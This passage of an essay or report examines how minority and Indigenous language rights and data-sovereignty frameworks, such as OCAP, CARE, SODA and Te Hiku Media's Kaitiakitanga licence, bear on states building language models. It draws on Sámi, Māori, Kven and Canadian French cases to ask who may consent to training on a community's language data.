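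Ordinary public services often have good reason to limit language rights by place of residence, because a town with three Sámi speakers cannot keep a Sámi-speaking clerk at every counter. Norway has sorted the municipalities in its Sámi administrative area into three categories, and speakers' rights in dealing with public authorities depend on the category. This reasoning mostly fails for software, because once a chatbot works in Northern Sámi, letting someone in Oslo use it costs almost nothing extra. Building and testing the chatbot for each further language still costs money, so the number of speakers still matters when a state decides which languages to add.

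### When a state has promised to protect a language

New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal went much further than the judges in Strasbourg. In 1985 a Māori language society and its chairman, Huirangi Waikerepuru, asked the tribunal to recommend official status for the language. A Māori person who could speak English then had no right to speak Māori in court. The courts relied on an English statute of 1362, passed to protect English from the Norman French used by the government.

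The Waitangi Tribunal (1986) based its reasoning on the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, in which the Crown guarantees *taonga*, or all things that Māori value highly. The Tribunal held that the Māori language was plainly one of these. It also held that a guarantee requires the guarantor to act if the thing is being lost, so the Crown had to do more than tolerate the language. Richard Benton, an expert witness, compared neglect of the language to protecting the kākāpō, a rare parrot, by sending a few to zoos and declaring open season on the rest.

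The Tribunal rejected the objection that Māori people could speak English anyway, because a language survives only if people have occasions to use it. It recommended a right to use Māori in the courts and with any government department or local body. But it did not want every public document in both languages, because translation and printing might cost $19 million a year and it thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

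A state with a duty of this kind could not leave Māori out of its model because Māori speakers know English or because the web contains too little Māori text. It would have to pay for new text, testing and speakers to correct the results, though it could begin with the services that people most need. The Tribunal's point about cost is weaker now than in 1986 because machines can draft translations cheaply, although someone must still check them.

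The report is much less definite about control. The Tribunal based its findings on the Māori text of the treaty, which promises chiefs "the fullness of control" over what they value. The claimants wanted each head of department to be responsible for promoting the language "under the control of Maori people". The Tribunal found requests of this kind too specific, and its own recommendations were mainly for services. They included a statutory body to foster the language and set standards for it, but the Tribunal left open who should sit on that body.

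When a government alone controls a service, a later government can easily cut it. On 23 October 2025 the Waitangi Tribunal (2025) released a report on the use of Māori in the public service. It found that the government had breached treaty principles by removing Māori from public agencies' names or making it less prominent, putting English first in official communications, and limiting language allowances for staff, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Waitangi Tribunal finds Crown breached Te Tiriti principles over te reo Māori* (2025). Dropping Māori from a chatbot would take a government less effort than renaming its agencies.

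### When speakers help to run the service

Section 23 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution, gives some English- and French-speaking parents a right to publicly funded schooling in their language in provinces where it is a minority language. The right applies where the number of children warrants it. In Edmonton, Alberta, 242 pupils attended a French-language school, but parents wanted a separate French school board to run it.

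In *Mahe, Martel, Dubé and Association d'Ecole Georges et Julia Bugnet v. Alberta* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada gave the parents part of what they wanted. It described a sliding scale, on which a few children may be entitled only to lessons in French, while a large number may justify a separate school board. The position on the scale depends on how many children would eventually use the service, what makes sense educationally for that number, and the cost. Edmonton had too few for a separate board, so the court held that French speakers should have seats on the existing one, at least in proportion to their number of pupils. These members alone would decide on spending, programmes and hiring for French instruction.

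The court gave two reasons for including control over schools in the right to schooling. Decisions about staff and programmes affect pupils' language and culture, and French speakers had not been able to rely on the majority to look after their concerns in the past.

Richards (1991) argued that the judges in *Mahe v. Alberta* had read control into a text that does not mention it. He had represented Saskatchewan in the case, so he was not neutral, but he had good historical evidence. The main dispute before 1982 was whether children could get minority-language schooling at all, and a royal commission had rejected separate school boards. He also argued that parents no longer needed seats on a board, because they could now go to court if a province refused them a school.

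His objection is more convincing about whether a school exists than about what happens inside it. A judge can order a province to open a classroom but cannot supervise every choice of teacher or textbook. Similarly, a court might order a ministry to include French in a language model, but it would be a poor judge of which regional usage to teach the model or which mistakes to fix first.

If a state applied the Edmonton arrangement to a national model, a minority would have seats on the body that oversees the model. The minority's representatives alone would vote on some matters, such as the budget for their language, the choice of speakers who test the model in it, and the new text that the project commissions. This would work for parts of the project that can be separated by language. It would not work for the decision to publish the model's weights, because one set of weights contains all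 the languages. The minority's representatives could vote on that decision but could be outvoted.

Section 23 covers only English and French, so Cree speakers cannot use it. The parents won because the constitution already gave them a right to instruction, and most linguistic minorities elsewhere have no comparable right.

### The case for including a language without collective consent

Supporters of quick inclusion can argue from the state's duty to serve its citizens equally. When public offices answer questions through a language model, people whose language it handles badly get worse service than their neighbours. The state therefore has to include their language, and it needs text to do so. If it must first wait for the whole community to agree, people who need a doctor or a teacher this year will go without.

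Sámi-language services have gaps to fill. The Council of Europe's experts found a severe lack of teaching materials in Lule and South Sámi. Since 2022, Norwegian public bodies have had a legal duty to use qualified interpreters where a person's legal protection or care requires it, but they can get exemptions until 31 December 2026. The Sámi Parliament warns that there are too few interpreters, which can harm legal protection and the quality of services. The Sámi AI Lab, a research group based partly at the Sámi University of Applied Sciences, says Sámi children and elders lack psychological tests standardised for them, which makes diagnosis harder. The lab considers it urgent that Indigenous peoples are not left behind by AI.

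Leaving a language out of one model can also make it harder to include in the next. If a model works only in Norwegian, Sámi speakers will use it in Norwegian and write less Sámi text for later models to learn from. The Waitangi Tribunal's argument that a language needs occasions for use applies here.

A consent rule also gives power to whoever can withhold consent. Six members of a ten-person language academy board could keep a translator from thousands of speakers who want one. Since Article 27 rights belong to individuals, a young Sámi speaker could fairly ask why her elected representatives, let alone an unelected board, should decide whether a public chatbot works in her language.

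This argument justifies a good deal, and it is strongest when the state wants to use published official documents to build a public service that most speakers clearly want. If a representative body refused even that, a speaker who needed the service would have a stronger claim than the body.

But a state can have a duty to provide and pay for a service without deciding everything about it. Norway must offer Sámi pupils instruction in Sámi, and the Sámi Parliament issues the curriculum regulations for Sámi as a school subject, which determine much of what the lessons cover. This division of control is contested, since the Sámi Parliament also asked for authority over Sámi content in other subjects and did not get it.

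The need for a service justifies using only the text that the service requires. A health chatbot needs medical vocabulary and ordinary conversation, but not recordings of family stories or songs that people shared in confidence. Patients' need for translations therefore does not justify a ministry taking a whole archive.

Removing the need for consent gives the decision to a few officials and engineers, who may not speak the language, rather than to ordinary speakers. Anyone who objects to six board members keeping a language out should also object to six officials including it on whatever terms they like. A better way to deal with the risk of obstruction is to set a deadline for talks and begin with public documents in the meantime.

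The Sámi AI Lab wants developers to include Indigenous data and expertise when they build core models, and wants Sámi-led governance of the results. It does not treat urgency as a reason to bypass Sámi institutions. Its work is evidence that speakers can want a model soon and still want to control how it is made.

### Why the Sámi Parliament objects to merging the two statuses

A ministry planning a national model may find it convenient to group all small languages under one budget and one advisory panel. The Sámi Parliament in Norway has objected to a similar grouping in treaty monitoring.

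The Sámi meet the criteria for a national minority, so Norway's duties under the Framework Convention cover them. For years, though, the Sámi Parliament did not want Norway to include the Sámi in its minority policy, because their rights under the International Labour Organization's convention on Indigenous peoples go further. In 2020 it agreed to meet Council of Europe representatives, mainly because the Framework Convention requires states to protect minority languages. It regretted the result. In comments printed by the ministry Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet, it complains that the Council's advisory committee largely set Sámi language questions against those of the national minorities, in an "unfortunate mixture" of Indigenous and minority rights. The Parliament now maintains that the Framework Convention does not directly concern the Sámi people.

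The Sámi Parliament objects to treating minority protection as a substitute for Indigenous rights, but it accepts that the European language charter covers Sámi, since the Council of Europe has no separate convention on Indigenous languages. It welcomed the charter's Part III protection for Lule and South Sámi, and it wants Norway to add Pite, Ume and Skolt Sámi under Part II. Norwegian law also lets the Sámi draw on both bodies of rights, because the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development's *The Sami Act* (1987) requires authorities to apply the act in accordance with international law on Indigenous peoples and on minorities.

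For a national model, a shared panel could reduce the Sámi Parliament to one voice among several. The Parliament is an elected body with 39 members and, unlike the other panel members, has a legal right to be consulted by the state. It would lose that right if officials counted its seat on the panel as consultation. A shared budget would also encourage the groups to compete, because more money for South Sámi would mean less for Kven.

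Kven speakers could answer that the distinction does little for them. Their language has very little presence in the media and needs more teaching at every level, and a child who cannot find a Kven schoolbook needs one whether or not her people are Indigenous in law. This is a good argument for giving Kven as much technical help as the Sámi languages, and engineers can use many of the same tools for both. But it doesn't show that the same body or rules should govern them.

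### What a national minority can still demand

Kven speakers in Norway, for example, have minority protection but no recognised right to self-determination. They can demand that the state not block their language in a public model that already handles it well. If the state includes other languages of similar size, they can ask for an objective reason for leaving theirs out. They can also cite Norway's Language Act, in force since 2022, which makes public bodies responsible for protecting and promoting Kven.

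Communities can also insist on being heard before developers make the important choices. The European language charter requires states to take account of the needs and wishes of the groups that use a language, and the Framework Convention requires effective participation. For Kven, one of those choices is what to call the language. Some speakers call their language Finnish and want it protected under that name. A developer who sorts all their writing into the Finnish collection, or removes everything labelled Finnish from the Kven one, takes a side in that disagreement, perhaps without knowing it exists.

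If the state does nothing, the minority can build its own tools. The Framework Convention's right to run private schools suggests, by analogy, that a state should not obstruct a privately built Kven model, though it need not pay for one. Individual writers and speakers also keep whatever copyright and privacy rights they have.

Kven speakers probably cannot demand that Norway stop training on lawfully published Kven text on the grounds that the community has not agreed. This matters most to minorities that want to keep their language out of models. Some organisations of Sinti, a Romani people in Germany, have long opposed public teaching of their language because they prefer to keep it among themselves. They could argue that a public model that can generate the language interferes with their enjoyment of their culture under Article 27, and that a state that takes account of speakers' wishes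 should respect a wish for privacy. Nobody has tested that argument against a language model.

A state can grant more than treaties require. French speakers in Edmonton got exclusive authority over French instruction without anyone having to decide whether they were a people. Norway's parliament could pass a law giving Kven speakers the same kind of authority over the Kven part of a national model.

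## Indigenous data-governance frameworks applied to model training

Indigenous peoples seeking authority over their part of a national model can start from rules they have written themselves, whereas a minority like the Kven would need a new law. Since the late 1990s, First Nations in Canada, Māori, Sámi and others have drawn up frameworks for Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data from and about them. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that this means a people's own laws should apply to its data, whichever country the data are in.

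Most of these frameworks were written for health surveys, official statistics or university research, so a ministry that wants to follow them when building a language model has to work out much of the detail itself.

### The main frameworks

The oldest framework is OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. The committee in charge of a First Nations health survey drew it up in 1998, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre, a Canadian non-profit, now looks after it and holds the trademark. Under *ownership*, a First Nation owns information about itself collectively, much as a person owns her own medical details. *Control* covers every stage of research and record-keeping. *Access* entitles the nation to see and use data about itself, whichever institution holds them. *Possession* means physically holding the data, so the nation does not have to rely on a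 university or ministry to respect its ownership.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers, data practitioners and activists, published the CARE principles in 2019 in response to the movement for open research data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In 2016 a group of scientists had published the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR data need not be open to everyone, but researchers must define the conditions of access. The FAIR principles do not specify who should set those conditions, and CARE was written to address that omission.

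"Authority to control" matters most for consent. It includes free, prior and informed consent to the collection and use of data, and a people's right to govern its data through its own institutions and protocols. It also covers how data represent a people. This is relevant to value-tuning because a model that explains a burial rite to strangers is representing the people who practise it.

In *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the alliance puts each community's own standards ahead of CARE and lists several from Australia. A model builder therefore has to find out which local rules apply, because citing CARE is not enough to comply.

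Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, published six principles in 2018, covering authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Under one of their 16 sub-principles, free, prior and informed consent should be the basis for collecting and using all data from or about Māori, and stronger governance should make up for less definite forms of consent. The governance rule suits general-purpose models, whose builders cannot list every later use when they seek consent.

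The 2023 Māori Data Governance Model turns the principles into guidance for government agencies on matters such as collecting, storing, sharing and reusing data. The demographer Tahu Kukutai and colleagues wrote it for Te Kāhui Raraunga, a charitable trust that runs data projects for the national forum of tribal leaders.

The Saami Council, a non-governmental body that brings together Sámi organisations from four countries, adopted the SODA principles at Hetta, Finland, in April 2024. The name stands for Sámi Ownership and Data Access. According to the Saami Council's *Sámi Ownership and Data Access (SODA)*, the principles have five main points:

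- People should collect, store and use Sámi research data for the collective benefit of the Sámi.
- The Sámi and their representative institutions should have authority to control their data.
- They should also have a right to own the data.
- Researchers, institutions and data custodians must uphold Sámi rights when they process research data.
- Ethical principles that put Sámi well-being, dignity and autonomy first should guide the whole life of the data.

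The council based SODA on CARE, but its explicit claim to ownership is closer to OCAP. SODA's stated purpose is to give the Sámi control over data that they "have been involved in producing". That would include an interview with a Sámi reindeer herder, but perhaps not a Norwegian journalist's article about her. This scope is narrower than the UN Expert Mechanism's definition of Indigenous data, which includes anything about Indigenous peoples, and it is easier for a model builder to apply.

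None of the frameworks is law in itself. A First Nation can write OCAP into a research agreement or its own legislation, but Canada has no general statute that enforces it. The Saami Council is not one of the Sámi parliaments. According to Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, New Zealand has neither a Māori data sovereignty law nor collective rights in its Privacy Act. It lacks these protections even though conditions there are unusually favourable. Māori make up about 17 per cent of the population, and Kukutai describes the tribes as a considerable political and economic force.

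### Applying rules for datasets to a trained model

One criticism of the frameworks is that they were designed for datasets and barely address trained models. An archivist can find a recording in a dataset and return or delete it. After training, what the model learned from that recording is spread across billions of numbers and mixed with what it learned from everything else. Under OCAP's possession rule, a First Nation should hold its own tapes, but the rule doesn't settle who should hold a model trained on them. Brown and colleagues want Māori authority to last until research data are either returned to the community or destroyed, but neither outcome fits a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

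Māori authors have begun to adapt data-governance frameworks to AI. Brown and other researchers have reworked the Māori principles for algorithms, and in October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga added an AI framework to its governance model. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), the framework calls for regular bias checks, clear accountability and the ability to change or leave a system that turns out to be prejudiced. It also recommends an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. These measures mainly concern systems already in use, but Kirikowhai Mikaere, Te Kāhui Raraunga's lead technician, also raised training. She said that people had provided data "but not really with the permission" to use it to develop AI.

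In the meantime, a builder can apply CARE's "authority to control" at each step of making a model. The table shows what that would involve for material from an Indigenous people. The table is an interpretation, since the frameworks do not spell out these steps.

| Step | What the builder would have to do | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Identify the people that the material comes from, ask its own institution before copying, and record the conditions | Relying on a website owner's permission, or on the lack of an opt-out |
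| Filtering | Let the people's language experts decide what to remove, including well-written text that contains restricted knowledge | Leaving the choice to software that guesses the language and deletes unusual text |
| Training | Agree beforehand on the purpose and on who will control the weights, and ask again before using the material in another model or in value-tuning | Treating agreement to one model as agreement to its successors |
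| Testing | Let speakers design the tests and delay the release if the model fails them | Publishing an average score across all languages |
| Release | Get the people's agreement to the terms on which others may copy and use the model | Publishing the weights under a licence that the builder chose alone |

The first row is hard to apply because institutions often don't know what data they have. Brown and colleagues write that universities in New Zealand have no internal means of tracking Māori research data. Neither the universities nor Māori can govern data they can't find. Brown and colleagues recommend keeping records of where data came from and what responsibilities go with it. A model builder with trillions of words from the web has the same problem on a much larger scale.

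Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, runs a system of digital labels for cultural and biological collections. Communities use the labels to record where material comes from and what protocols and permissions apply to it (Creative Commons, *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data*, 2026). The Passamaquoddy have labelled the 1890 recordings of their language, now in the Library of Congress. Kukutai notes that the labels are not legally enforceable but are useful to institutions that want to do the right thing. A crawler that copies only the text of a page may miss the label, so model builders would have to program their software to find labels and keep them with the text, which would cost little compared with training the model.

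The last row conflicts with releasing model weights openly, as the Apertus team and others have chosen to do. A people might accept open release for a model trained on official documents or news reports. If it did not, the builder could leave its material out of the public model and train a separate version for the people to run on its own servers. The state would then pay for two models and have full use of only one. Many ministries would resist this arrangement, but it would let the people keep its authority while the national model stayed open.

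### Te Hiku Media's archive and speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, has put into practice much of what is in the table. Five tribes own it collectively. Since 1990 it has broadcast and archived interviews with elders, and its staff have taped important community meetings. In May 2013 elders and other native speakers met at a *marae*, a communal meeting place, and passed two resolutions that led the station into digital work.

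*He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the station's history of this work, explains why the station built its own website for the archive. It needed to reach members of the tribes, 84 per cent of whom live outside the region, but Google's terms of service let the company create derivative works from uploads, which might include using a recording to train a commercial system. The station still uses social media to reach its audience, but directs people to platforms that Māori broadcasters control.

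Staff digitised thousands of hours of old audio and found that transcribing native speakers by hand was very slow. In 2018 the station won a grant from the Ka Hao Fund, a government fund for Māori technology projects, to teach computers the language. It then asked the community for recordings. Within ten days it had 310 hours of speech paired with text, according to Hickey (2022), who interviewed the journalist Karen Hao about the project. Software can learn from this labelled speech which sounds go with which spellings.

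IC Magazine reports that the recogniser released in 2021 was 92 per cent accurate. Seven of the station's staff describe its later development in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024). The training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, some of it in English, and the share of words the recogniser got wrong fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The team measured these error rates on its own test sentences, so they are not directly comparable with other companies' results.

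The station's staff apply the frameworks when they collect and filter data. Data and language specialists check every recording before it enters a training or test set, removing offensive material and withholding knowledge that is not open to everyone. They also choose recordings to suit their purpose, such as showing learners how a native speaker sounds. For a general transcription tool, they choose recordings of men and women of different ages from different tribes.

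The specialists also have a say in testing. They read the transcripts as well as the error rate, because a model's error rate can improve while its Māori gets worse. The recogniser was once dropping text when a second person started speaking, so they built a test from an hour of the station's radio news, which switches between a presenter and interview clips. They can also stop a release, and once held back a version with a better error rate because it had begun to misspell a northern pronunciation.

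The station did all this with public money. In 2019 it won a state grant for Papa Reo, a platform for language tools, which was the only community-led project outside the universities funded by that programme. The station kept control of the recordings, so a state can support language technology for an Indigenous people without taking over the people's data.

Most of this evidence comes from people who work at Te Hiku and have reason to present its work favorably. Te Hiku also had advantages that few communities have, above all its own large archive and decades of trust. Some of the speech came from other parts of New Zealand, so the station's authority over those recordings rests on the speakers' agreement rather than on the station's ownership by five northern tribes.

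### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Even a people that keeps its data on its own servers must decide what outsiders may do with its tools, and Te Hiku wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence to set those terms. The name refers to guardianship, which was also the starting point for the Waitangi Tribunal's Wai 262 report. Separate versions of the licence cover the Papa Reo API, through which other software uses Te Hiku's models; Kaituhi, a transcription website; and Rongo, a pronunciation app.

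Te Hiku Media calls itself the guardian of its material, not the owner. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the data, the models Te Hiku derives from the data, and the tools it makes from both. The guardian of the recordings is therefore also the guardian of any model trained on them, a point that OCAP leaves open.

Te Hiku may grant access to the tools to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Kukutai reports that everyone who wants to use the API must sign a legally binding agreement. A company that breaks the terms has broken a contract, which is easier to act on than a breach of principle.

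According to Kukutai, the API licence forbids surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori language data, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* also prohibits any attempt to use the website to build Māori data sets and language-processing models. Without that clause, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train a rival speech recogniser on the transcripts.

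People who upload recordings to Kaituhi remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku Media may use them to improve its services. The Rongo app processes recordings on the learner's phone, and Te Hiku Media receives them only if the learner chooses to share them. Te Hiku Media then becomes the guardian of the shared recordings and may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation. It promises to use them only for purposes that fit the licence and the revival of the language.

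*He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* describes a rule that any benefit from the data goes back to its source and into the station's work for the language. The rule doesn't set a percentage or provide for paying individual speakers.

Te Hiku describes its license as "living" and expects to revise it. Anyone who wants to reuse the text for another project needs Te Hiku's approval.

The Kaitiakitanga License's explicit bans are clear enough for a company's lawyers. Its requirement to respect Māori customs is much less clear, since an outsider may not know what those customs require in a given case. Te Hiku can settle this by talking to applicants, but it acknowledges in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its small team cannot respond to every request. It prioritises Indigenous communities and organisations committed to supporting them.

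That staff shortage affects Māori too. The Kaituhi ban on building Māori data sets and models makes no exception for them. If a southern tribe transcribed its own archive with Kaituhi, it would apparently have to ask Te Hiku before training a model on the transcripts. Te Hiku might well agree, but Māori often object when someone else has this kind of control over Māori data. An exception for a tribe's own recordings would fix the problem.

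Others object that Te Hiku benefits from open technology without giving enough back. Its first speech recogniser used DeepSpeech, an open design from the non-profit Mozilla, and later versions use an open design from the chip company Nvidia. Te Hiku answers that most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open material, so richer companies would gain most if it released everything. This is a good reason to restrict speech recordings, which a large company can use at once and which speakers gave for a particular purpose, but a weaker reason to restrict software that contains no one's voice.

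### Whisper and three questions about its data

OpenAI took the opposite approach with Whisper, a speech recogniser released in September 2022. It trained the models on 680,000 hours of audio from the web and made them public. The data included 1,381 hours labelled as Māori, according to Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. That is about 0.2 per cent of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its ten-day appeal. The real amount may be smaller, because software estimated the language of each recording. For example, OpenAI found that most of the translation audio labelled as Welsh was actually English.

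Four members of Te Hiku's team responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, picked out the three questions they ask about such projects:

1. Where did the builders get their Indigenous data?
2. Who gave them access to it?
3. Who gave them the right to make a derived work from the data and then open-source it?

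An archive that grants access to data may have no authority over derived works, so a builder can have a good answer to one question and none to the next. On the first question, OpenAI said only that Whisper's training data came from the web. It did not respond when Context asked for comment.

Whisper can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the audio was already online, the models are free, and a Māori speaker with no connection to Te Hiku can use them without asking anyone. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that tools using generative AI can "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages. But he said it is up to Māori whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, should speak Māori, and that the communities that data come from should decide whether and how others use the data.

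A poor free tool can also harm communities. If a company offers a free Māori speech recogniser, customers may be less willing to pay for a better one from Te Hiku, which has to fund language specialists. It is unclear whether this has happened. Te Hiku still receives grants and has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

A user called mmitchell posted *Māori language governance & removal* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The user proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without the Māori audio and work with Māori on how it may use their data. A reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version of Whisper.

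### Principles that bind only the willing

The other main criticism of the frameworks is that developers who already respect Indigenous peoples will follow the rules, while the rest can ignore them with few consequences. For example, the Kaitiakitanga licence could not stop OpenAI from collecting Māori speech elsewhere on the web, because OpenAI had signed no agreement with Te Hiku.

In 2021, the Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown had breached the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi by failing to actively protect Māori interests. The claim, Wai 2522, concerned the electronic commerce rules in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among eleven countries around the Pacific. These rules limit a government's power to stop data from leaving the country, make companies store data locally, or demand the source code of their software. The Tribunal did not think the agreement's exceptions were enough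 to remove the risk to Māori knowledge.

The finding did not bind the government, but it identified a problem that developers' goodwill cannot solve. If New Zealand passed a law requiring companies to keep Māori recordings in the country, a trading partner might challenge it under the agreement. Māori would then have to rely on the agreement's exceptions, which might protect the law.

The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru notes in *AI and data governance* (2025) that New Zealand's national AI strategy mentions neither the Treaty of Waitangi nor the Māori data sovereignty principles. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* argues that Māori data sovereignty must be fundamental to any national approach.

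Sámi institutions are at an earlier stage. In a speech to the UN's Expert Mechanism, *Presideantta 1. sáhkavuorru EMRIP 18. sešuvnnas*, the president of the Sámi Parliament of Norway said that the Parliament has begun to explore data rules inspired by OCAP. *Indigenous Data Governance* (Siri, Gaup and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two panels at a Sámi science conference. Participants wanted AI that supports the language and health care, but they worried about misuse of data outside Sámi control and called for specific Sámi protocols. SODA's five points had existed for more than a year by then, which suggests that researchers need more detailed instructions.

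Principles can still gain some force without a statute if research funders recommend or require them. *Indigenous Data in Sápmi* reports that the Swedish Research Council highlighted CARE in its 2024 guide to good research practice. An Indigenous institution can also set up a decision-making body. The Sámi Parliament of Finland's *Research Ethics Council of the Sámi Parliament* describes a council that grants or refuses collective prior consent for research, and for other activities that may affect Sámi culture and traditional knowledge. The developer of a Finnish national model would therefore know where to apply for consent, although a commercial developer might dispute that it had to.

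The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to a foreign company than to a state. A government that funds a national model can write CARE or SODA into the grant agreement and withhold payment if the builder doesn't comply. It can also require the builder to publish a list of its sources, which would make the conditions easier to check. A ministry can follow the principles even though they are not law, and one that claims it cannot has chosen not to.

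### UNESCO and data commons

UNESCO has recently supported another approach, in which communities build institutions to manage their own data. On 22 September 2026, it held a meeting in New York with Microsoft and The GovLab, an American research centre on governance, where Indigenous leaders, technologists, researchers and companies discussed "data commons". The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* defines these as shared arrangements through which communities decide collectively how others access and use their data, and ensure that benefits return to them. For example, several small communities could keep their recordings in one collection and negotiate together with a national model's builder.

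The organisers have started a programme to help people set up data commons. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that the programme will give five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of online training and mentoring, after which participants will present their proposals to possible funders. The programme includes no commitment to pay for the servers and staff that a data commons needs every year, though UNESCO itself has stressed that such projects need sustained support.

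The meeting did not create a binding framework. AIthropology Lab points out that a technology company helped convene a discussion about the terms on which communities should share data. The company was Microsoft, and Mapuche leaders had opposed its Mapudungun version of Windows two decades earlier. Microsoft's involvement could bring money and technical help, and the communities in the programme may end up better prepared to refuse the company. But a company that needs language data has an interest in commons that share their data, so communities would be wise to get independent legal advice before agreeing to anything.

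### Has any state programme adopted a framework?

No state language-model programme is known to have formally adopted OCAP, CARE, the Māori principles or SODA. CENIA's rule of using data only with permission falls short of these frameworks because the permission comes from whoever holds the data.

New Zealand has come closest, though not with a national language model. A government digital lab made the Kaitiakitanga licence its default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that staff put the licence wording inside images, reports and videos so that people who copy the files still see the conditions. The practice could help builders of training collections, who have the same trouble keeping conditions attached to text.

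Papa Reo is the more important precedent because the state paid for its language models and left the data under Māori guardianship. However, its tools mainly transcribe and teach the Māori language, and Te Hiku can refuse a user whose purpose it dislikes. A ministry that funded a general-purpose model on the same terms would have to accept that an Indigenous organisation could refuse access to some of the ministry's own departments.

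## Who may consent on a community's behalf

A ministry willing to accept a refusal still has to know whom to ask. Six parties could plausibly claim to speak for a community: an elected parliament, a tribal or clan authority, a language academy, the speakers who supplied the material, the archive that holds it, and the state. Each party's claim has a different basis, which justifies some decisions much better than others.

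### Grounds for claiming authority

An elected body can claim to speak for a community because the community's members chose it and can vote it out. This is a good basis for decisions that affect everyone, such as whether to work with a national model at all, but a weak basis for decisions about particular works. In Sámi custom, for example, a personal joik (a song that portrays someone) belongs to the person it portrays, not to its composer, so a parliamentary majority cannot give it away on that person's behalf.

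Clan and tribal authorities rely on custom, which often specifies who is responsible for what. Ganalbingu custom, for instance, identified who had to protect the ritual knowledge in John Bulun Bulun's painting. Custom helps less with things that a whole people shares, such as a language. Each Mapuche community traditionally has its own chief, who has no authority over other communities, so no chief could consent to the use of Mapudungun, the Mapuche language, on behalf of all Mapuche.

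A language academy can judge whether a translation is good, as the Rapa Nui academy could, while most elected politicians cannot. But experts disagree, and speakers may not have chosen them. The Academia Mayor de la Lengua Quechua in Cusco writes Quechua with five vowels, while Peru's education ministry uses three. A model builder who treated the academy's approval as the consent of Quechua speakers would be taking one side in a long dispute on behalf of millions of people who live far from Cusco.

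Speakers have the best claim over their own words, but a single speaker cannot consent to releasing a secret that a clan holds in common. The law can let an organisation consent on behalf of authors who never joined it, as Norway does with the licensing body Kopinor, but this covers only copyright.

An archive's custody of recordings does not give it authority to consent for the people recorded. Between 1911 and 1914 the researcher Frances Densmore recorded more than 270 songs by over three dozen singers at Standing Rock, a reservation in North and South Dakota. Most of her collection is now in the Library of Congress, according to the North Dakota Council on the Arts' *Project underway revisits century-old recordings made at Standing Rock*. The library can decide who handles the wax cylinders, but the singers performed for a woman who was writing a book, and nothing they agreed to gives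 the library authority to approve, on their behalf, the use of their songs in a language model.

A state's claim to represent all its citizens is not enough to let it consent for a minority community, as Norway's history shows. From the 1840s Norway pressed the Sámi to become Norwegian, and many lost their language. In 1997 King Harald apologised for this, saying that the state was founded on the territory of two peoples. Even a state with a better record would be giving itself permission if it consented for the community, because a national model is the state's own project.

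### What the Sámi Parliament in Norway can decide

The Sámi Parliament in Norway is about as strong a representative body as a model builder is likely to find. Voters elect its 39 members from seven constituencies that cover the whole country, so Sámi voters who move from the north to Oslo keep their vote. To join the electoral roll, people must declare that they consider themselves Sámi. They must also either speak Sámi at home, have a parent, grandparent or great-grandparent who did, or be the child of someone on the roll.

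Norway's Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development (Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet) lists six areas in which laws or regulations give the Sámi Parliament authority. They include Sámi heritage sites, the protection and development of the Sámi languages, school curricula and the use of the Sámi flag. The Parliament also advises on the spelling of Sámi place names. None of the six areas covers training data. The Parliament can claim a mandate from voters, a legal responsibility for the languages and a right to be consulted, but it cannot license a novelist's work or waive a speaker's privacy rights. If it approved a national model, the ministry would know that elected Sámi politicians accepted the project, but would still need permission from the people whose work it wanted to use.

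When legislators created the Sámi Parliament in 1987, they agreed that its authority could not be settled permanently. Norway could expand the Parliament's powers to include a say over Sámi data in state-funded models, as it did with curricula.

South Sámi also has its own constituency, but members of the Parliament from the other six could outvote its representatives and approve a use of South Sámi recordings that those representatives oppose. One possible remedy is for members from the South Sámi constituency to vote separately on South Sámi material, much as only the French-speaking members of the Edmonton school board decided on French instruction. This remedy would be imperfect because many voters in the constituency do not speak South Sámi.

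### When a language crosses borders

Northern Sámi speakers live in Norway, Sweden and Finland, and each country has its own Sámi parliament. Norway's parliament cannot consent for people in Finland, but a model trained on text from Norway will write Northern Sámi for readers in both countries. The Saami Council works across borders, but Sámi voters do not elect it. Governments once tried to make the three parliaments' electoral systems more similar as part of talks on a Nordic Sámi Convention. The talks ended in 2016, according to the Saami Council's *Statement on the Reform of the Sámi Parliament Act*.

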